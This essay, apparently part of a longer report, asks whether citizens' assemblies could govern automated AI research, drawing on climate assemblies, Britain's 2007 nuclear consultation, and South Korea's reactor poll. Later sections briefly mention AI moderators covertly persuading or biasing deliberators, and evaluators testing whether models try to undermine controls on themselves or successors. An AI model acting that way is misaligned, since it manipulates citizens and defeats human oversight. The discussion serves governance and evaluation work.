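Members came from 49 countries, so about three-quarters of the world's countries had no members. An assembly of this size couldn't avoid that, because each member represented roughly 79 million people.

The members spent 68 hours online over 11 weeks, with help from interpreters and local hosts. Curato and colleagues concluded that the members learned a good deal but deliberated less than they might have. Many treated the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers. The experts had recorded their talks in advance, so members had little chance to question them. Although the members came from very different backgrounds, they expressed a fairly narrow range of views. Hardly anyone challenged economic growth, for example, or doubted climate change.

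Recorded talks would do more harm in an assembly on automated AI research, where members would need to find out why the experts disagree. Curato had chaired an advisory committee for the project, and her research centre was a founding partner, so the evaluation's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

The assembly had little influence on the summit. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to two choices the organisers made to keep the assembly independent. The organisers did not actively seek formal endorsement from the UN's climate body, because they feared capture by powerful governments. They also considered steering members towards coal, which they expected to be a major topic at the summit, but decided not to interfere.

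The timing made matters worse because the organisers announced the declaration on the first day of the summit, long after most of the negotiating had taken place. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the summit's president praised the assembly, but neither the summit nor any government formally endorsed its recommendations. The share of members who expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference fell from about 70% before the summit to just over half afterwards.

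A successor was already being planned by January 2024. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, by Landemore and Rich Wilson, one of the 2021 organisers, describes plans to launch a permanent assembly at a UN summit that September and suggests AI as a subject. A permanent assembly would help with timing because it could start work well before a negotiation, but it would still need somebody with power to agree to listen.

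The 2021 organisers called their attempt to connect with the summit "docking", but they mostly presented the declaration at side events. The Citizens' Track on AI could do better with its "docking points" only if the UN's Global Dialogue agreed beforehand which questions it wants citizens to answer and when it will respond.

### From climate policy to AI research

Climate assemblies started from settled science, and the national ones usually had a target that their government had already adopted. The French assembly looked for ways to cut emissions by 40%, and the British assembly looked for ways to reach net zero. No government has set a target for the pace of AI research, and experts disagree about how much automation will speed up the research. An assembly on this subject would therefore have to choose the target itself, and climate assemblies provide very little evidence of how well citizens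 would do that.

Without a target, it would also be harder to hold anyone to the result. The French members could give their government 2.5 out of 10 because they had the 40% target to compare its plans with. If an assembly told labs to automate their research "responsibly", every lab could claim to be complying. Members would do better to ask for something an outsider can check, such as a maximum share of research that AI systems may complete with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's figure of 26% suggests that a lab can measure this, though a lab could also meet the limit by changing what it counts as supervision.

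Governments also had more power over climate policies than they have over the automation of AI research. The French state can ban French flights and restrict building on French land, but private companies in a few countries decide how far to automate AI research. An American president could copy Macron and promise to send citizens' proposals to Congress, but President Trump's view of the AI race makes this unlikely.

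A lab's chief executive could make a more credible promise than Macron's, because no parliament would have to approve the proposals. Investors could still object, and rivals might not follow.

The French convention's way of influencing policy seems more likely to carry over to AI. The convention strengthened officials who already wanted to act but were losing the argument. There are such people in AI too, including the lab employees who have called for a slowdown. An assembly would probably help them most by backing a specific measure they had already worked out, such as giving outside auditors access to research agents' logs. A general appeal to slow down would give them much less to use against colleagues who disagree.

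## Whether those who convene a deliberation control its result

If a citizens' assembly is most useful to people who already have a measure in mind, those people have a reason to steer it towards that measure. The convener makes several routine decisions before and after the members meet, and any of them can affect the result. A convener or an interest group can therefore capture a deliberation, turning it to its own ends, without lying to the members or rigging a vote.

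### Seven decisions

In rough order, a convener decides:

1. **Whether to hold a deliberation.** A lab can consult the public about its chatbot's manners and never about how much research the chatbot does.
2. **The question.** Its framing can put some answers out of reach.
3. **The timing.** A panel that reports after the decision can only comment on it.
4. **The budget.** Money determines whether members get one day or ten.
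5. **The contractor.** The company that runs the event may hope for more work from the same client.
6. **Publication.** The convener may hold back the briefing drafts, the transcripts or the whole report.
7. **The reply.** The convener chooses which recommendations to accept and how to describe what it does about the rest.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every panel is fair. If each of five independent panels has a 30% chance of approving a lab's plans, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The lab could then publish only an approving panel's report, without having influenced any of the members.

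### Britain's nuclear consultation

The British government used most of these methods in 2007. In 2003 it had promised the fullest public consultation before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It consulted in 2006 and backed new stations that July, despite many submissions against nuclear energy, according to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*. Greenpeace went to court and won. World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* (2007) quotes the judge calling the consultation "misleading" and "procedurally unfair".

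The government restarted its consultation in May 2007, stating a "preliminary view" that energy companies should have the option of building nuclear power stations. On 4 July the new prime minister, Gordon Brown, told MPs that "we have made the decision to continue with nuclear power", as reported in World Nuclear News' *Gordon Brown positive on nuclear*. The citizens did not meet until 8 September, days after Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and WWF had pulled out of the consultation, accusing the government of having already made up its mind.

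On the day, 949 people gathered in nine cities. The research company Opinion Leader recruited them, ran the events and drafted the handouts and slides. Daily Research News' *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008) identifies Opinion Leader's head as Deborah Mattinson, an adviser to Brown.

The main question in the nuclear consultation began "In the context of tackling climate change and ensuring energy security", and asked whether giving companies the option to invest in new nuclear stations would be in the public interest (Nuclear Engineering International's *Government listens to public* gives the wording). openDemocracy's *Problems with the nuclear consultation* (2007) objected that research had already shown that people accept nuclear power more readily when they see it as a response to climate change. Greenpeace also objected to the other questions. Participants read a statement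 that nuclear stations could make an important contribution to cutting emissions, and the organisers asked how satisfied they were with the government's proposal on waste.

Greenpeace (2007) complained to the Market Research Society, the industry's professional body. In October 2008 the society's Market Research Standards Board found that Opinion Leader had broken the rule that researchers must take reasonable steps not to lead people towards a particular answer.

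The ruling is useful because the materials had seemed thoroughly checked. A citizens' advisory board met three times, 30 members of the public tested the drafts, and environmental groups and the nuclear industry commented on them. But the ministry collected the last round of comments, decided how to respond and proposed the changes. Opinion Leader approved the changes without having seen all the comments, kept no record of who had changed what or why, and did not review the finished materials as a whole. The outside groups never saw the final drafts. In its ruling, the board found several examples of inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information and said the breach was "not a minor or trivial" one.

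The Market Research Society could do little about the breach. Opinion Leader had to correct its procedures, but it rejected the ruling, saying the society was not competent to judge such new methods. The government pointed out that the board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints and that the events were one part of a much larger consultation, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*. Ministers had already approved new nuclear stations nine months earlier.

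### Control over opinions and control over their use

The government had less control over what participants thought. The share who were very concerned about nuclear waste fell from 69% to 60% during the day, and the share very concerned about safety fell from 61% to 53%, but 90% were still at least quite concerned about waste. Only 44% agreed with the government on the main question, while 37% disagreed and most of the rest were neutral. Because no group received balanced materials for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that agreement was due to the handouts.

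But ministers did not need a majority. The business ministry (BERR) wrote in *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008), the white paper that announced the decision, that the consultation "was not a referendum" and that it had given more weight to arguments than to numbers. That is reasonable, since one person's strong argument can matter more than a show of hands, but it also meant that no vote at the events could have stopped the policy.

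The white paper did address some of the public's worries by promising more resources for the nuclear inspectorate and a law to make nuclear operators set aside money for decommissioning and waste. The consultation may have prompted these measures, or ministers may have planned them anyway. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, concludes that it is hard to gauge how far the events influenced policy.

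The courts probably constrained the government more than the industry's rules did. They had already forced it to repeat the consultation. According to Daily Research News' *MR Case 'Could Spark More Challenges' to UK Nuclear Plans* (2008), lawyers warned the government in November 2008 that further challenges could delay the programme by a year or more if the outcome still seemed decided in advance. A lab that ran a biased consultation on its own research would usually face no such risk, because private companies have no general duty to consult the public.

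The evidence also took time to obtain. The government withheld some documents about Greenpeace's complaint, and the information regulator did not rule until June 2010, when it upheld a complaint about how the government had handled requests for information (ICO's *Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2010)).

### Contractors who need the next contract

Opinion Leader was part of a growing industry of consultants who design and run deliberations. In *Can the market help the forum?*, Hendriks and Carson (2008) found that these consultants behaved more like a professional community than like competitors. Hendriks and Carson thought the consultants could promote deliberation to governments, but that deliberation as a whole would suffer if business motives fully replaced democratic ones.

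Emmeline Cooper interviewed eight such practitioners in Britain and eight in Germany while the nuclear consultation was under way. Cooper and Smith (2012), in *Organizing Deliberation*, report that most thought their clients had some commitment to democracy. The practitioners complained more about confusion than about manipulation, and several were surprised that officials could not say what their question was. But they also described clients who shut down discussion of awkward issues and feared losing control of the outcome.

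A company that refuses a bad brief loses money, and a competitor will probably accept the work. One British practitioner called refusal "quite an expensive ethical stance to take". Practitioners at nonprofits felt less of this pressure. The British industry discussed a code of conduct but settled for general principles, partly because a strict code might have prevented experiments and partly because cheaper, less principled companies could ignore a voluntary one.

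The sociologist Caroline Lee spent five years studying the American public deliberation industry for her book *Do-it-Yourself Democracy*. Christopher Beem's *Review of Do-It-Yourself Democracy by Caroline Lee* (2016) summarises her worry that facilitators end up limiting the conversation for companies that want to smooth over plant closures, or for politicians who want cover for budget cuts. Participants can discuss which services to cut but not whether to cut any. Beem finds this criticism fair but thinks Lee offers too little evidence for her larger claim that deliberation serves "extreme capitalism".

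Those who convene a panel can't count on getting the answer they want. South Australia's jury rejected a nuclear waste plan that the state had promoted, NICE's citizens criticised the questionnaire NICE used, and members of the French climate convention gave the government 2.5 out of 10. These cases don't show how often conveners steer panels, however, because a panel that agrees with its convener may have been steered or may simply agree. Even after the panels reported, President Macron could still reject proposals and NICE could still tighten its rules.

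### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have run several consultations of their own, mostly surveys and online exercises rather than full mini-publics.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Who kept control | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Rules for a chatbot | The organisers, who moderated proposals and set the cut-off | They trained a research model on the public's rules |
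| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | 10 teams, which recruited their own participants | Ways to gather public input on AI behaviour | OpenAI, with outside experts helping to pick the teams | The teams built prototypes, and OpenAI formed a team to continue the work |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–24 | Nearly 6,500 people in 2022, and over 1,000 in each of two later forums | Harassment in virtual reality, then chatbots | Meta, with outside partners in 2022 | Landemore cites no resulting decision |
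| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How its models should behave | OpenAI | OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour |

None of these exercises covered how far a lab should automate its research. The companies asked about their products' behaviour and kept decisions about pace to themselves.

The best documented case is the one run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The organisers started with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more, of which 275 remained after moderation. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, and also rules that a constitution could not put into effect, such as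 "The AI should report illegal activity". They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic automate less of its research, because a rule for a chatbot's answers could not bring that about.

The organisers then sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the probability that a member of one group agreed with it by the probability that a member of the other group did. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, a threshold they chose so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

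This method was much stricter than a majority vote, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. One with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would have scored 0.67 and failed. The formula protects minorities, but it also filters out most contested ideas. A limit on automated research could have been left off the list despite support from a large majority.

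Huang and colleagues disclosed these choices and published the data, so others can see what a different cut-off would have done. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and maths. But the team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

OpenAI spent $1 million on the ten grants described in its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The report says some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how AI models behave. A lab that recruited a panel online could therefore tilt it in its own favour without meaning to. Another team's guidelines, even those on vaccine information, each had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents. OpenAI promised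 to build public input into its models.

The companies say they consult the public because they should not decide alone. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI argued that no one person or organisation should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It reported that the people it surveyed largely agreed with its Model Spec, and that it had adopted changes where they did not. That is more uptake than most of the climate assemblies achieved. But OpenAI wrote the document, ran the survey and chose the changes, so nobody outside the company could make it accept a change it disliked.

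Landemore advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme and writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could support. She is just as critical of Anthropic. In 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users about their hopes for AI, yet the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts. She argues that there is already proof that public input works, but that "the will to use it" is missing. She wants the labs to run much larger consultations, so she is not objecting to company-run deliberation itself.

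The Collective Intelligence Project has worked with both labs. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes the project's partnership with OpenAI on "alignment assemblies". With so few potential clients, an organisation that specialises in this work could find it costly to offend one, as Cooper and Smith's practitioners did.

### When the moderator is an AI model

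Landemore's plan for a worldwide deliberation relies on AI models to question participants, moderate their discussions and summarise their views. This would save a lot of time, but it would give whoever supplies the models another way to influence the result.

Some of that influence could be unintended. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. A model with such values might treat a religious objection to self-improving AI as marginal and leave it out of the summary. Human facilitators' biases differ and partly cancel out across an assembly, but a single model moderating every table would bias them all in the same direction.

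A model could also change members' minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that covert persuasion had a much smaller effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot that covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21.

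An assembly doesn't exactly match either setting. Its moderator is supposed to be neutral, so any persuasion would be covert, as in the eight-week test. But members would discuss the subject for hours rather than come across it now and then, and they would probably have weaker opinions on automated research than on economic policy. The risk from a slightly biased moderator may therefore be greater than the one-point result suggests, but the 21-point result isn't a good estimate of it either, because that chatbot was openly trying to persuade.

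Organisers could test whether AI moderators shift the result by randomly assigning each table a human or AI moderator and comparing the votes. With 80 members in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 15 percentage points, or more if members at the same table influence one another. The test would probably detect a 21-point shift but miss a 5-point shift.

The conflict of interest is clearest when a lab's model moderates a debate about that lab's research. Suppose Claude summarised a discussion of whether Claude should design its successor. Anthropic would have trained the moderator, would profit from one answer, and would know far more than the participants about how the model behaves. The losing side would find even an accurate summary hard to trust. Using a rival lab's model would not solve the problem, because the rival might gain from slowing Anthropic down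 or might share Anthropic's interest in avoiding industry-wide limits.

Landemore suggests having several models debate one another, so that their disagreements leave a record, though she admits that a few labs would still control all the models. It would be safer for an independent organisation to run an openly available model on its own computers, publish the model's instructions, and use it only for transcription and translation. Even then, members should check translations of disputed passages. Human facilitators would run the discussion, and members would approve every summary.

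### Safeguards against capture

Independent funding would reduce a lab's control over the budget and the choice of contractor. Labs could pay a compulsory levy into a fund, and a separate body could decide how to spend it. Public money alone does not guarantee independence, since the Danish government withdrew the Board of Technology's funding. Fixing the levy for several years would make it harder to cut funding in response to an unwelcome report.

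An oversight board with members from different sides is a weak safeguard if the sponsor decides the final text, as the nuclear consultation shows. A board for a panel on automated research would need to approve the final briefing, see every comment on the drafts and publish a log of the changes. It would also need critics who are willing to stay. When the environmental groups left the nuclear consultation, they denied the government their endorsement but also left participants with fewer people to point out what the handouts omitted.

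Giving members control of the agenda addresses framing more directly. They could have the right to reword the question, call their own witnesses and report on issues the convener left out. But they may then ask for things the convener can't deliver. Cooper and Smith's interviewees gave the example of Britain's debate on GM crops, which the environment ministry commissioned although the issues also concerned other departments. A panel convened by a lab might likewise ask for an international treaty. The lab couldn't deliver one, but it could pass on the request and publish it.

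A convener with a duty to reply can easily satisfy it by describing existing policy, as several governments did after their climate assemblies. A more demanding rule would require the convener to publish its current plans, and any options it had already ruled out, before the panel met. If the British government had done this in 2007, participants would have known that they could influence the safeguards for nuclear power but not the decision to allow it. Some might have stayed at home, and ministers would have found it harder to present the events as part of an open decision.

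These safeguards apply only once somebody has agreed to hold a deliberation, so a lab that expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to hold one. To remove that choice, a law would have to require a panel in set circumstances, such as when enough voters sign a petition or when a lab applies to let its AI systems do research without close supervision.

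## Speed and access to confidential information

A law that required a citizens' panel before a lab could loosen its supervision of automated AI researchers would also have to set a deadline for the panel. While the panel worked, the systems it was judging would keep improving, at that lab or at its rivals.

Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and a model counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds at half of them. Suppose a panel starts work when AI can do eight-hour tasks. At the four-month rate, AI could do 13-hour tasks if the panel reported after three months, 38-hour tasks (about a working week) after nine months, and 180-hour tasks (more than a month of full-time work) after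 eighteen.

Assemblies take longer than their handful of weekends suggests, because somebody has to find the money, hire a contractor and recruit the members first.

| Exercise | From commissioning to report | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's nuclear deliberation, 2017 | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 14 months | 11 times | 4 times |
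| Climate Assembly UK, 2019–20 | 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |
| Scotland's climate assembly, 2019–21 | 21 months | 38 times | 8 times |

The pandemic delayed both British assemblies, so they could have been somewhat quicker. But acting on a report takes more time. The French parliament passed its climate law 27 months after President Macron announced the convention, and in that time task length would have grown more than a hundredfold. Task length is a crude measure of how far advice has aged, since a model that can do tasks 11 times as long isn't 11 times as dangerous. Still, a panel that took 14 months would be advising on systems its members had never heard about.

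### Answers that expire and answers that last

How quickly a recommendation goes out of date depends on the reason for it. A panel might advise labs to have people choose the experiments because AI is bad at choosing them. That reason would no longer hold once a model chose well. If the panel gave the same advice because people ought to control the direction of research, better models would not undermine it.

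Conditional rules can also last. They take the form "if auditors observe X, the lab stops until it shows Y". For example, a panel might decide that once AI systems complete half of a lab's research with only high-level supervision, the lab may not expand their role until its staff pass an outside audit of how well they understand the work. The panel's members don't have to predict when AI systems will reach that threshold.

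Citizen deliberations have to finish before AI reaches the capability threshold they are meant to address. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every *d* months, a threshold *k* times the present level is *d* × log₂(*k*) months away. A threshold of ten times the present level is about 13 months away if doubling takes four months, but less than seven months away if it takes two. A nine-month deliberation would finish in time only in the first case.

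A rule can also outlast the test it depends on. METR found that one Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, which was close to the longest task METR could measure without writing new ones. There would have been no test for a rule that took effect at 100 hours. A panel would therefore do well to name someone who can replace a measure that no longer works, and to say what the measure was for.

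### South Korea stops building and asks

Pausing the activity under review gives a panel more time. For this reason, Cambridge halted its riskier gene-splicing experiments, and South Korea halted construction of two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, in 2017.

Moon Jae-in had promised during his presidential campaign to halt construction of the two reactors. But when he took office, the work was almost 30% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Critics objected to the waste, and people near the site had expected jobs. The government said it would consult citizens, and work stopped in late June, as Chung reported in *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* (2017). The company building the reactors expected a three-month suspension to cost it about $88 million (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion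 of Korean units*), roughly 6% of the amount already spent.

A nine-member committee ran a deliberative poll, which Participedia describes. The committee surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 from the 5,981 willing to take part, balancing the group by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 471 stayed to the end of the 33 days. Each participant received a 70-page book with a chapter by each side, and half the copies printed the opponents' chapter first. Experts checked the numbers in these chapters but not the other arguments. Participants also had online lectures from both sides and could send in questions. In mid-October they met for three days, discussed the issue in groups of nine or ten, and questioned advocates for each side.

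The committee's surveys tracked their opinions.

| Survey | Resume construction | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| On arrival at the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| At the end | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When everyone had to choose in the final survey, 59.5% wanted to resume construction and 40.5% wanted to stop. Both sides had grown because nearly all the undecided members made up their minds. Among members with an opinion, support for resuming had been 57% at the start, so the balance hardly changed. A poll in August that ignored the undecided would have pointed to the same decision, but it would have missed members' views on long-term policy. In the final survey, 53.2% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run, so many members were willing to finish these two reactors and then build fewer.

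Moon accepted the result within two days and asked supporters of his campaign promise to respect it (World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*). He kept his policy of building no further reactors, which a later president abandoned in 2022. Few panels in this field have made a leader drop a public commitment, and the result went against what the convener was known to want. Moon may also have welcomed a way out of an expensive promise.

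Members complained that the fast process left them too little time to talk. The four group discussions lasted an hour each, which gave each person about 25 minutes in total, and the groups spent part of that agreeing on a question for the advocates. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) also criticised the process for giving too little weight to residents near the plant. A national sample of 471 would include hardly any of them. Others thought that stopping construction before the vote put pressure on members to vote against the reactors, but the panel didn't vote against them.

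The Korean case is good evidence that several hundred people can settle a pending technical decision in three months. They had advantages that a panel on AI would lack. Nuclear power was familiar, the choice had two clear options, and both sides had their arguments ready. Most importantly, the government could keep the site idle, and no rival gained much from the delay. A government would need similar power over AI labs, and if it paused only one lab for three months, the other labs' models could by the end handle tasks 1.7 times as long as before. Pausing a single experiment, such as a trial of unsupervised research agents, would delay the lab less than pausing all its research and would give the panel a question closer to the one the Koreans answered.

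### Standing bodies and online panels

Governments can save time by setting up a citizens' body before they need it. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, which has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, created a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot. The council picks subjects and convenes separate assemblies to discuss them, and parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal. Paris has had a standing assembly of 100 residents since 2021, and its members drafted a homelessness bill that the city council adopted in 2024. The Brussels region's permanent climate assembly, which began in 2023, recruits a new group for each cycle.

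All three avoid most of the delay before the first meeting, because the budget, the staff and the procedure for replying already exist. That delay lasted more than five months for the French convention. If its members had been able to start at once, task length would have grown about 4.4 times by the time they reported, instead of 11.

Standing assemblies save less of the time that members need to learn. Each new group in Brussels has to start from the beginning. Members in Paris can build on what they learned earlier in their term, but Bagg warns that long service also gives lobbyists more time to influence them. AI also changes so quickly that members' knowledge would go out of date within a term. Members of the East Belgian council serve for 18 months, during which the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 23-fold, so a similar council on AI would need regular new briefings. None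 of the three bodies has dealt with a subject that changes so quickly.

Meeting online saves travel and makes it easier to assemble people at short notice. Oregon held an online citizens' assembly on recovery from Covid-19 in July and August 2020, only months after the virus arrived, but many of the controversies it discussed were already well under way.

The speed of deliberation depends mainly on how many hours a week people with jobs can spare. Members of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate put in 68 hours over 11 weeks, or about six a week. At that pace, the 100 hours that the Cambridge board spent on gene splicing would take 16 weeks. Members serving full-time, as jurors do, could finish in under three. Paying people to take three weeks off work would probably save more time than any software.

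### AI mediation

Software might still help members find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

In the experiment, members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements. A second model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The system counted these predicted rankings like votes and showed the group the most popular drafts. The members ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce a revised set. Finally, the members chose between the best original statement and the best revision. The round took about 15 minutes.

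Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended less divided than they began. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. But the mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers picked at random for the role, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine can do better than a trained facilitator.

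Tessler and colleagues point out other limits. After members wrote their criticisms, the system gave minority views disproportionate weight. It may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. It does not gather evidence or run a live discussion, and participants answered questions they could form an opinion on without a briefing.

Briefing would take up most of an assembly on automated AI research. If an assembly lasts 60 hours and ten of those go to drafting, even instant drafting would only cut it to 50 hours, and it wouldn't shorten the months of preparation. A statement that everyone can accept might also be vague about the very point a minister needs settled. The system might be more useful for connecting many small groups. South Korea's 50 or so groups could each send the advocates only one question per side, and the advocates would have learned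 more from a good summary of everyone's questions. Organisers would still have to guard against bias in the model.

A language model can write the transcript of an imaginary deliberation within minutes. Organisers could use the transcript to look for viewpoints they had forgotten to include. It can't replace the panel, because it contains no citizen's judgment.

### What only the labs know

Even a panel that worked quickly would need evidence, and the labs hold much of the evidence on automated research. Public tests measure what released models can do, but Anthropic notes that they can't measure how much AI speeds up the labs' own work. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's study of Anthropic used performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. Even METR did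 not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

Even with full access to the confidential evidence, a panel would need help interpreting it and might get conflicting advice. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

But the difference between public and confidential information can matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review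 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a panel had set a rule to take effect at a twofold speed-up, readers of the public report would have thought the lab was safely below that level.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

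Outside evaluators have been working inside two of the labs since autumn 2026. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives a METR team access similar to an employee's and lets the team publish its conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the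 choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and information, much as the company's own risk staff do | Its own assessments; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories but can't veto publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work |
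| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and selected evaluations | Findings on released models only; OpenAI can request further redactions |

METR could brief a citizens' panel on what it has published and say whether it thought a redaction was justified, but it could not reveal the redacted material. Transluce could tell the panel nothing about its results on internal models. This is a serious gap because labs use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a panel that heard only about released models would not learn about the newest models doing that research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control may arise during this internal use, before release.

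A recent dispute in Britain suggests that a panel would struggle to get more. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrets might justify not publishing the material but did not prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. White had also mentioned that Dario Amodei had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and anyone setting that limit would want the evidence the company was withholding.

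### Juries that hear secret evidence

Ordinary people already handle confidential material as jurors. American federal grand juries, which have 16 to 23 members, hear evidence in secret and decide whether to charge someone with a crime. In cases about trade secrets, a judge can clear the public from the courtroom while the jurors listen. Jurors in criminal trials involving classified documents do not need security clearance, and American law lets the judge replace the documents with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence.

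A small panel on AI could work in a similar way, in a closed room, with no phones and a legal duty of silence. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking, cutting the panel from 100 members to 12 would lower the chance of any leak from 63% to about 11%. A lab might still refuse, since one detail about training methods could be worth a great deal to a rival. A panel of 12 could also easily miss a view held by a sizeable minority.

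Secrecy also makes it harder for the panel to persuade the public. A trial jury can announce a verdict without giving reasons, partly because lawyers for both sides have tested the evidence, but a citizens' panel has to rely on its reasons. If it asked the public to accept a speed limit because of data they couldn't see, it would be asking for the blind deference that Lafont objects to. The panel would at least need an advocate who could see the same data and challenge the lab's account of it.

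Summaries are more practical, if the lab doesn't write them. The evaluators could answer the panel's questions without revealing the lab's methods. For example, they could say whether research has more than doubled in speed and how sure they are. The dispute over Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on the wording of such an answer, so the panel should be able to ask follow-up questions.

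Conditional rules would further reduce citizens' need for confidential information. Citizens could debate and write the rule in public, and evaluators with access could determine whether a lab had met the condition. Citizens would need to understand what the evaluators measure, but would not need to see the confidential results. For now, though, evaluators work inside the labs under voluntary agreements. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Unless a law guaranteed evaluators' access, a lab that expected to meet the condition could limit what they measured.

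## Which decisions about automated AI research fit a citizens' body

Some of the decisions that labs and governments face about automated AI research leave a citizens' panel little to do. A panel is most useful when the answer depends on values, members have months to work, they can judge without seeing the labs' secrets, and somebody can act on the result. The ratings below are rough judgements on those four points.

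| Decision | Part that is a value judgement | Time for an answer | Confidential evidence | Who could act | Fit for citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow research without human direction | Large | Months, if asked early | Some | Legislatures, labs | Good |
| What triggers a pause | Large for the acceptable risk, small for the measure | Months, beforehand | Little to write the rule, much to apply it | Labs now, governments later | Good for the acceptable risk |
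| What lifts a pause | The same | Months beforehand, weeks once it begins | The same | The same | Good only beforehand |
| Who adjudicates | Large | Months | Almost none | The same | Good |
| What labs must disclose | Moderate | Months | Some | US states, Congress, the EU | Good |
| A limit on the speed of capability growth | Large for the acceptable risk, small for the number | Months, then regular revision | Much | Congress, or several governments together | Partial |
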